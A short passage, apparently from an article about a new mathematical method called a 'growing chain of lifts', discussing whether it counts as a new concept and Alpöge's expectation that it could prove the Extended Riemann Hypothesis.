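These efforts should also help settle whether the growing chain of lifts is a new concept. If it works only for this theorem, people will probably remember it as an ingenious combination of existing parts. Alpöge expects the method to prove the Extended Riemann Hypothesis too, given more time. If other mathematicians or models can use it on problems its inventors never considered, it will have a much better claim to being new.
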